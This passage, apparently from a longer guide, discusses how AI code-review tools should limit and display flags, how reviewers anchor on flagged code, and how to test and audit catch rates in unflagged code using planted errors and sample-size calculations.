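A high resolution rate doesn't make comments on readability more valuable than comments on faults. Renaming a variable is easy, while a possible fault in payment code may take an hour to investigate. A tool that learned only from resolution rates would gradually favour comments that are easy to act on.

Developers replied to only 1,056 (about 7%) of the 15,652 unresolved comments. Some who didn't reply may have read the comment and made a change without saying so. In the 470 unresolved discussions that the researchers examined, developers had accepted the comment in 114, the code was a deliberate choice in 112, and the comment was wrong in 67.

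A stricter measure of adoption gives a much lower figure. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined comments proposing specific replacement code in 300 open-source projects, and counted a suggestion as adopted only if the merged code had moved closer to the proposed code.

| Subject of the suggestion | AI suggestions adopted | Human suggestions adopted |
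|---|---|---|
| Improving the code | 16.8% | 59.2% |
| Defects | 16.7% | 53.7% |
| Tests | 7.6% | – |
| Effects on other systems | 6.5% | – |
| **All suggestions** | **16.6%** | **56.5%** |

The two studies disagree mainly because they count different things. A developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing anything, or fix the fault differently than suggested. OpenAI's figure falls in between. Developers there changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. A team should therefore decide what counts as acting on a flag before setting a target for it.

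None of these figures directly measures precision, since developers can ignore real faults and accept unnecessary edits. Neither Cynthia and colleagues nor Zhong and colleagues tested whether developers would have acted on a larger share of the comments if the tools had made fewer.

### How many false alarms developers tolerate

Companies have faced the same problem for much longer in deciding how many warnings to show from static-analysis tools, which look for suspicious patterns in code without running it. The "false-positive rate" usually reported for these tools is the share of warnings that are false, so a rate of 10% means a precision of 90%.

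*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes Google's experience up to January 2018. Google counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no useful action in response, even when the fault is real. It allows up to 10% of the warnings shown in code review to be effective false positives, but allows none from checks that stop the code from compiling.

Reviewers at Google can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" beside a warning. If too many people find a check unhelpful, Google switches it off until its creators improve it. At the time, the system analysed about 50,000 changes a day and reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times, or only about once for every ten changes.

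Google's earlier attempts to use warnings from a tool called FindBugs went badly. In one week in 2009, hundreds of its engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings and fixed 640, or 16%. Many of the rest were real faults but not important enough to fix. Google later showed the warnings in code review, but that failed too, partly because false alarms made developers lose confidence in the tool.

Better wording can also remove some effective false positives. One of Google's checks correctly warned that a text-formatting function had received too many values. Developers kept reporting the warning as a mistake because they didn't know that the function recognised only the placeholder `%s`. After Google added this to the message, the reports stopped.

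Others report somewhat looser standards. *Deploying Static Analysis* (2022) says that very roughly 20% of warnings are usually false positives, and that correct but uninteresting warnings are usually more common. It argues that this is acceptable because the code's owner can dismiss an irrelevant warning quickly, but people who don't know the code take longer. AI-written code may have no owner who knows it well, so irrelevant warnings could take longer to dismiss. TechBeacon reports that Facebook aimed for developers to fix 70% to 80% of the bugs its tools flagged.

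Even the strict threshold in the 1,000-line change falls far short of these standards. To reach 90% precision with a hit rate of 30%, the tool could flag at most about one in 3,000 correct lines. A simple check for a known pattern may achieve that, but the line scores and region rankings available for silent defects are much less precise.

Google's limit also conflicts with the inspection rule, which can justify checking a flag with a 1% chance of being right. One way to satisfy both is to use two kinds of flag. A comment that claims the code is wrong should have high precision. A less prominent mark that means "check this carefully" could have much lower precision, provided it appears only where a fault would do serious damage.

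### When a short list makes the rest look safe

Showing very few flags creates the opposite problem, because reviewers may assume that everything else is correct. In the 1,000-line change, the strict threshold leaves seven faults among 987 unflagged lines. The average unflagged line has a 0.7% chance of being faulty, only slightly less than the 1% before the tool ran, so the lack of a flag is very weak evidence that a line is safe.

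A short list of flags could even lead reviewers to catch fewer faults than they would with no flags. Suppose a reviewer without flags would catch four of the ten faults. With flags, they catch 80% of the flagged faults but skim the other lines and catch only 20% of the faults there. With the strict threshold, the reviewer then catches 2.4 + 1.4 = 3.8 faults, slightly fewer than without the tool. At the same rates, they catch 4.8 + 0.8 = 5.6 with the medium threshold. Reading the unflagged lines matters more when the tool flags fewer of the faults.

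Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk" and warn that teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. This warning applies to OpenAI's own tool, because OpenAI chose to let it miss somewhat more faults in return for fewer false alarms.

An interface can at least avoid implying that unflagged code is correct. For a tool with a 30% hit rate, "No regions scored above the limit; this tool misses most faults" is less misleading than "No problems found". *Does Order Matter?* also suggests showing how much of each file a reviewer has covered, which would help people notice code they have skipped.

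### Four ways to limit the flags

A builder can limit flags by score, number or severity, or let users decide.

| Limit | What happens on a long change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | The number of flags grows | Can overwhelm the reviewer, and needs reliable probabilities |
| Fixed number | The number of flags stays the same | Flags correct code in a sound change and leaves out faults in a bad one |
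| Severity | Only serious concerns appear | Depends on judging the severity correctly |
| User's setting | Each person sees a different amount | Colleagues may not see the same flags |

With a fixed threshold, a flag means the same thing in every change, and a sound change may get no flags. A fixed threshold works best for short changes or tools with few false alarms.

Flagging a fixed number of items makes the reviewer's work predictable. Liu and colleagues call this number a "review budget". Their tool at Meta highlights the *hunks* (blocks of neighbouring edited lines) that most influenced the risk model. It estimates influence from the model's attention weights, a rough guide to which parts of the input the model used. They tested the tool on changes that had caused outages, where engineers had identified the lines responsible.

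| Hunks highlighted | Changes where a highlighted hunk contained a responsible line | Average share of the change to read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 15% |
| 2 | 54% | 26% |
| 3 | 64% | 38% |

Flagging a second hunk increased coverage by 23 percentage points and reading by 11, while a third increased coverage by only about 10 points and reading by 12. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend flagging two. Highlighting the top 30 individual lines covered as many outages as flagging two hunks and required slightly less reading, but scattered lines are harder to understand without the surrounding code.

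These results are preliminary. Almost all of the published percentages are multiples of 1/26, so the test may have included only about 26 changes. All of them had caused an outage. Among 1,000 ordinary changes, only about two would cause one, so putting two highlights on each change would produce about 2,000 highlights for two outages. Meta reduces this problem by showing highlights only on changes the model rates as high risk. Early users still sent 48 negative responses and 7 positive ones, and those who explained their complaints mentioned highlights on test files, automatically generated code and routine patterns. The researchers did not measure whether the highlights helped reviewers find faults.

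A limit by severity comes closest to the inspection rule, because it accounts for the possible loss. But severity alone ignores probability, so a tool could fill the list with extremely unlikely disasters. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a research review, reports that alerts with several levels of urgency have proved feasible in single-site medical studies, which is limited support for using them in code review.

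Letting users set the threshold for flagging has some experimental support. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested *U-Lens*, a tool that ranks doubtful passages in long AI-written answers and lets users set that threshold. Eighteen people who could check only a limited amount worked more efficiently with U-Lens than with a display of confidence cues, and reported less workload. U-Lens also explained each concern and suggested what to do about it, so the improvement may have had little to do with the threshold. The participants were also checking prose, not code.

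When Google let individual developers filter FindBugs warnings, they ended up with inconsistent views of the results. OpenAI's reviewer lets a team keep its preferences in a file with the project, so everyone can work from the same reporting threshold. The team can ask for only the most certain and critical faults, as many findings as possible, or anything in between.

For a large change, combining these limits is probably better than using any one alone. The tool could drop flags whose expected saving doesn't justify the time needed to check them, rank the rest by expected saving per minute of checking, and show as many as fit the time available. A reviewer with 10 minutes who needs about 2 minutes per flag would see roughly five flags. The rest could stay in a list the reviewer can open, and the team could set the time budget for each project.

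The team can then use "Not useful" clicks to improve the settings, but it shouldn't apply the same limit on wrong flags to every kind of check. If 95% of the flags on misspelled labels are wrong, the tool should stop showing them. The same rate could be acceptable for permission checks, where one missed fault might cause days of work.

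## Checking that reviewers still find errors in unflagged code

A team can't learn from "not useful" clicks whether reviewers still find errors in unflagged code, because those clicks only concern flagged code. The main experiment on this question used written reviews rather than highlights. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues gave developers a ready-made list of comments on a program and recorded which problems the developers then reported.

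### Starting from a ready-made review

The 29 participants had all worked as professional developers and averaged 11.4 years of programming experience. They reviewed small Java or Python programs of 75 to 528 lines, such as a stopwatch, a tic-tac-toe game and a number converter. The programs came from public code collections or from the researchers, not from an AI system.

The researchers planted 48 issues in 12 programs. Most concerned structure or documentation. Only 22% of those in the Java programs and 36% of those in the Python programs affected what the code did. Participants completed 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions:

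- They had no AI review.
- They started from a review by ChatGPT Plus, which then ran on GPT-4.
- They started from a review that named every planted issue. The researchers wrote it, had ChatGPT reword it, and told participants that it was automatic.

Participants who received a review could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own.

| | No AI review | ChatGPT review | Review naming every planted issue |
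|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review, on average | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review, on average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Different lines that the reviewers commented on, in total | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Median time | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
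| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Reviewers kept an average of 89% of the issues that ChatGPT raised. Their final reviews were longer but contained no more of the planted issues than reviews by people working alone. ChatGPT had already named 42% of the planted issues on average, so the reviewers seem to have added very few of the rest.

Two other developers rated the severity of each issue from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the other issues that people found without AI averaged 1.8, and the other issues that ChatGPT raised averaged 1.6. ChatGPT therefore mostly added minor points. It missed some serious faults, including one in the number converter, which used base 8 instead of 16 for hexadecimal numbers and so would turn 31 into `37` instead of `1F`. The two raters agreed only moderately, so small differences in these averages mean little.

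The AI reviews didn't save time either. The differences in the table are not statistically significant, and the researchers discarded 13 of the 72 timings as measurement errors. Still, even people with a perfect list had to check each comment against the code. They spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for people who wrote a review from scratch.

### How strong the evidence for anchoring is

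Tufano and colleagues conclude that reviewers focused on the code the AI review flagged, an example of anchoring. The line counts support this. Individual reviewers commented on about as much code in every condition, but those who started from the same AI review tended to comment on the same lines. A team that assigns two reviewers to a change would therefore gain less from the second reviewer if both start from the same AI review.

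More reassuringly, having the complete list does not seem to have stopped people from finding other problems. Each program had about four planted issues. By a rough count from the paper's figures, people without an AI review found two of these and 5.7 other issues, while people with the complete list reported all four and 5.6 others.

A more direct test would compare how often people with and without ChatGPT's review found the planted issues that it missed. The published results don't include this comparison. The issues ChatGPT missed may also have been harder for people to find, which would explain why reviewers added so few.

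The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. If people catch half the planted issues alone, the paper's statistical model is consistent with them catching anywhere from about a third to two thirds when they have ChatGPT's review. GPT-4 is also an old model. A better model would leave fewer issues for people to find, but people might also trust it more and search less.

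### How correct flags can reduce the number of errors caught

In the 1,000-line change, a short list of flags could lower the number of faults caught. The same can happen when a tool flags most of them. Suppose a change has ten errors, a reviewer without flags catches 40% of them, and a tool correctly flags six of the ten, with no false alarms. The reviewer now catches 50% of the flagged errors, because seeing the right line doesn't guarantee recognising the fault. The total depends on what happens to the other four:

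| | Flagged errors caught | Unflagged errors caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 2.4 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| With flags, if the reviewer still catches 40% of the others | 3.0 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| With flags, if the reviewer catches 30% of the others | 3.0 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| With flags, if the reviewer catches 20% of the others | 3.0 | 0.8 | 3.8 |

The flags do harm overall if the catch rate, the share of errors that reviewers find, falls below 25% in the unflagged code. A builder who measured only the flagged errors would see the catch rate rise from 40% to 50% whether or not this happened.

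The result can be worse when the tool misses the most serious errors. Suppose each flagged error would waste 60 minutes and each unflagged one 600. Without the tool, the reviewer prevents an average of 1,104 wasted minutes. If the catch rate in unflagged code falls to 30% with the tool, the reviewer catches more errors than without it but prevents only 900 wasted minutes.

Reviewers may anchor on flagged code because a bright mark attracts attention, because checking it uses up time, or because they assume the tool has already checked everything else. Showing the marks later might help with the first cause but not the others. Reviewers can also miss an error very close to the flag, as in the Base 7 function, where deleting the highlighted character left the code wrong for zero.

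### Evidence from other reviews

An earlier experiment found that pointing out one bug can help reviewers find others. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) asked 85 developers to review one of two Java changes. About half of them could see a previous reviewer's comment about one bug. Each change also contained another bug of the same type and one of a different type.

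| Bug in the visible comment | Remaining bug | Found with the comment | Found without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing check for an empty value | Same type | 13 of 21 | 2 of 17 |
| Missing check for an empty value | Different type | 14 of 21 | 14 of 17 |
| Unhandled corner case | Same type | 10 of 22 | 8 of 25 |
| Unhandled corner case | Different type | 13 of 22 | 16 of 25 |

The comment about a missing check reminded people to look for a fault that they usually ignored. Spadini and colleagues found no significant loss in detecting the other type of bug, and they conclude that existing comments are useful reminders. However, people who saw a comment found the other type slightly less often in both changes, and the groups were too small to rule out a substantial loss. Unlike a single comment from a colleague, a list of AI flags might also lead reviewers to think that the whole change has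 been checked.

A tool could use this reminder effect deliberately. For example, a flag on the `<=` in the timetable code could include the note "Check other comparisons of start and end times too".

The eye-tracking data in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* suggest that marking code doesn't make people more thorough. The 32 software practitioners spent up to 60% longer looking at a complex segment when a highlighted label identified it as AI-written, but their eyes moved across the code in steps of the same size as without the label. Many said they had reviewed the labelled code more carefully. The study didn't measure whether they found the planted faults, so it can't show whether the extra time helped.

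*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial of two versions of an AI assistant at WirelessCar, a company that makes software for connected vehicles. One version began with its own review, and the other only answered questions. Many developers preferred the first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. But one developer, who expected to concentrate on the AI's suggestions, said, "I feel like maybe I could miss something else." The researchers did not count the faults that people found with each version.

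No published experiment appears to have repeated Tufano and colleagues' design with a current model and AI-written code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for comparisons between people alone, AI alone and both together, and Rahman and colleagues call for controlled studies of whether reviewers rely too much on automation. A builder therefore can't assume that anchoring will be either severe or negligible.

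### Reading first and seeing flags afterwards

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after people have inspected the code themselves. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) make the same recommendation in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, based on a different kind of evidence. They found that ChatGPT-4 Turbo raised only 10% of the issues that human reviewers had raised in 179 pull requests, but about 40% of its other comments identified meaningful issues. Neither paper tested the recommended order.

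The closest tests come from medical imaging, where software has long marked suspicious areas on scans. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) trained people with no medical background to look for cancers in mammograms. They missed fewer cancers, with no more false alarms, when they searched each image before seeing the software's marks than when the marks appeared immediately.

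In another of Kunar's experiments, people could choose to see the marks after searching on their own, but they did so in only 34% of cases. A code review tool that initially hides its flags should therefore show them automatically once the reviewer has finished a first pass.

But the delay can make the first look less thorough. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people searched less of an image on their first look when they knew that computer marks would follow. They may have relied on the marks to catch what they missed.

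Results from radiologists are less clear. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a review of research on lung scans, found two studies that compared the two orders. Radiologists found about two percentage points more of the nodules when they read the scan first, but took longer. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) combined results from seven studies and found that radiologists detected more nodules with AI than without it. Its estimates of the effect on reading time were too uncertain to show which order was faster.

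A late flag may still affect a decision about code that the reviewer has already noticed. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports an experiment in which people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless lump when the computer had marked the wrong place. Similarly, a reviewer might spot a doubtful line and decide it must be fine because the tool didn't flag it. Saving the reviewer's first comments before showing any flags would at least reveal whether they dropped a correct concern.

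Reading all the code before seeing the flags suits a short change or code where a fault would do serious harm. It makes less sense for a change of several hundred lines, since the flags exist because nobody has time to read it all carefully. A reasonable compromise is to give the reviewer a fixed time for a first look, then show the flags, and reserve some time for a few unflagged regions that the tool picks at random.

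### Testing a flagging tool

A builder can test for anchoring directly by planting errors inside and outside the flags:

1. Collect at least 20 AI-written changes of the kind the team normally reviews, and repair any faults already in them.
2. Plant four errors in each of about half the changes, and leave the rest clean. The errors should pass the supplied tests and, where possible, resemble faults that have reached the team's users. Estimate the loss from each one before the test begins.
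3. Prepare two sets of flags for each faulty change. One set marks the first two errors and the other marks the remaining two. Add false alarms at the rate the real tool produces them, including in the clean changes.
4. Randomly assign each review to one of three displays: no flags, flags from the start, or flags after a first pass. Every reviewer should use all three displays but never see the same change twice.
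5. Ask reviewers to explain each fault or give an input that reveals it. Have someone who doesn't know which display they used score the answers.
6. Record the time spent on each file, and ask how likely it is that a serious error remains.

Using two sets of flags lets the builder compare how often people catch the same error when it is flagged, when only other code is flagged, and when nothing is flagged. Comparing different errors could be misleading. In the silent-defect experiment, which had no flags, people fixed the refund fault far more often than the timetable fault. If a tool had flagged only the refund fault, the low catch rate for the timetable fault would have looked like anchoring.

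This design measures how people respond to flags, not how well the real tool places them. The builder should also run a version with the tool's own flags, since a tool may systematically miss the errors that people find hardest to spot. Both versions should vary where the errors appear, because *First Come First Served* found that reviewers catch more in the first file than in the last.

Including clean changes in the test shows how often reviewers reject good code and makes errors less predictable. Kunar describes a laboratory study in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Kunar also cites evidence that misleading computer marks do more harm when targets are rare. Even if half the changes are clean, reviewers will probably do better in the test than at work, where errors are rarer.

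Asking for an explanation matters because reviewers can easily leave an AI comment in place. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, reviewers with the complete list scored close to 100% on planted issues by keeping comments they had received. Their scores don't show that they understood the faults or could have repaired them.

The results should give separate catch rates for flagged and unflagged errors at each level of severity. The builder should choose the main measure in advance. A good choice is the expected loss that reviewers prevent across the whole change, with the catch rate for serious unflagged errors as a check on anchoring. If the tool helps reviewers prevent more expected loss but sharply lowers that catch rate, the team could still use it and assign someone to read the unflagged code separately.

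### How many reviews the test needs

Suppose the builder wants to know whether flags raise the share of errors caught from 40% to 55%. A standard approximation gives the number of chances to catch an error that each group needs:

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
  = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0225
  ≈ 170
```

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two catch rates. The value 1.96 gives the test at most a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, and 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

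With one error per change, each group needs 170 reviews. With four errors per change, it needs fewer, but more than a quarter as many, because a careful reviewer will tend to catch more of the four than a careless one. Builders can allow for this by multiplying *n*, the number of errors needed per group (here 170), by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of errors per review and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a review are. If *ρ* is 0.2, four errors per review give a factor of 1.6, so each group needs 170 × 1.6 = 272 errors, or 68 reviews.

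| Difference to detect | Relevant errors per review | Reviews per group | Total for two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors: from 40% to 55% | 1 | 170 | 340 |
| All errors: from 40% to 55% | 4 | 68 | 136 |
| Unflagged errors: from 40% to 25% | 2 | 90 | 180 |
| Unflagged errors: from 40% to 10% | 2 | 18 | 36 |

Checking for anchoring takes more reviews than checking the overall catch rate, because only half the planted errors are outside the flags. To compare all three displays, the builder would need about 270 reviews of faulty changes, in addition to the reviews of clean changes. For example, 45 people could each review two faulty changes with each display. A small team could still detect a very large drop in attention, as the last row shows.

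These figures are rough, and *ρ* is a guess that the builder should replace after a pilot. Having every reviewer use every display can reduce the number of reviews needed, while using only a few different code changes increases it. By the same calculation, Tufano and colleagues' 24 reviews per condition could reliably detect only differences of about 25 percentage points or more.

Treating repeated measurements as independent can make a weak result look convincing. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) tested AI reviewers three times on each of eight cases. One setup found the planted defects in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14. The difference looked significant when Kwon treated the runs as independent (p = 0.017), but not after a correction for the repeated cases (p = 0.0625). Testing more people on the same eight changes would create a similar problem.

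### Auditing unflagged code in a working tool

Once a tool is in use, the team no longer knows where all the errors are. The team can estimate how many remain by regularly drawing a random sample of unflagged regions from merged changes (those already added to the product) and giving an auditor enough time to inspect them thoroughly and run new tests. The team can also mix in some flagged regions and hide their flags, so the auditor doesn't know which regions the tool left unflagged.

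Suppose an auditor inspects 300 of the 10,000 unflagged regions merged in three months and finds faults in 6. That 2% rate suggests about 200 faulty regions in total, but because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be from about 70 to 430. Even if the auditor found no faults, up to about 100 regions (1%) could still be faulty.

Auditors miss errors too, so the team can plant known errors in copies of some sampled regions and count how many the auditor catches. If the auditor catches 12 of 20, or 60%, the estimate of 200 faulty regions should rise to about 330.

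A uniform random sample may contain very little of the code that matters most, so the team could inspect 10% of the regions that handle payments or permissions and 1% of the rest. To estimate the total number of faults, it would count each fault found in the first group as 10 and each fault found in the second as 100. Research on where AI reviewers fail, such as *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), can suggest other kinds of change to sample more heavily.

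An audit shows how many errors remain but not whether the flags caused people to miss them. To find out, the team can hide the flags on a random tenth of changes while still recording where they would have appeared. It then audits the code outside those places in both groups. If more errors remain there when reviewers could see the flags, anchoring is a likely explanation. The team should exclude its most dangerous code from this experiment or give it a second reviewer.

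Meta has run randomised trials of this kind on its review tools, but they measured review time. In *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviews took longer when reviewers could see AI-written fixes for their comments, because they felt they had to check the fixes too. The slowdown disappeared after Meta collapsed the fixes for reviewers. A trial of flags could use the same method and add an audit for missed faults.

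A team can also plant errors in its normal review queue. Kunar describes a study that placed a mammogram known to show cancer among a clinic's regular cases, and trained readers missed the cancer 30% of the time. For code, reviewers should know in advance that planted errors may appear, and the system must block the changes that contain them from reaching the product.

### Tracing errors that escape

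An *escaped defect* is an error that someone discovers after the code has passed review. When this happens, the team should find the change that introduced the error and check what the reviewer saw at the time. This requires the tool to save its flags and any dismissals with every change, because a later version may flag different lines.

| What the record shows | What to investigate |
|---|---|
| The tool flagged the error and the reviewer dismissed the flag | Whether the explanation was clear, and whether too many other flags were wrong |
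| The reviewer corrected the flagged code but left an error in it | Whether the tool could suggest another case to test |
| The error was in unflagged code that the reviewer had opened | Whether the reviewer lacked time or knowledge, or trusted the tool too much |
| The error was in a file that nobody opened | How the tool orders files and shows which ones remain |
| The error was missing code | Whether the tool compares the change with the original request |

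A single case can't show that anchoring caused a miss, since reviewers also miss many errors without flags. Patterns across cases are more useful. For example, if most serious escaped defects come from unflagged permission code, the team could require someone to read all such code.

Escaped defects, the errors found after release, are a biased sample of the errors that remain. People quickly notice a crash on the login page, but they may take years to notice a slightly wrong total or a security hole that nobody has attacked. The number of reported defects also depends on how many people use the product and how easily they can report a problem. Random audits can find errors that haven't caused visible trouble, so a team needs both audits and counts of escaped defects.

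### What a low revert rate can't show

Teams often measure quality by the revert rate because it is easy to calculate. Like Meta's count of attributed defects, it leaves out faults that nobody notices or traces to the right change. It also leaves out faults that developers fix without reverting the change. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 changes contain a fault, people notice a tenth of those faults, and they revert a third of the changes with noticed faults. The revert rate is then about 0.17%. If the number of faulty changes doubles but people notice only a twentieth of the faults, because more of them are silent, the rate stays the same.

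By the formula above, reliably detecting a difference as large as the one Meta reported for ARCTIC (0.17% versus 0.33%) would take about 15,000 changes per group. A few hundred changes without a revert are therefore very weak evidence that reviewers still catch errors in the unflagged code.
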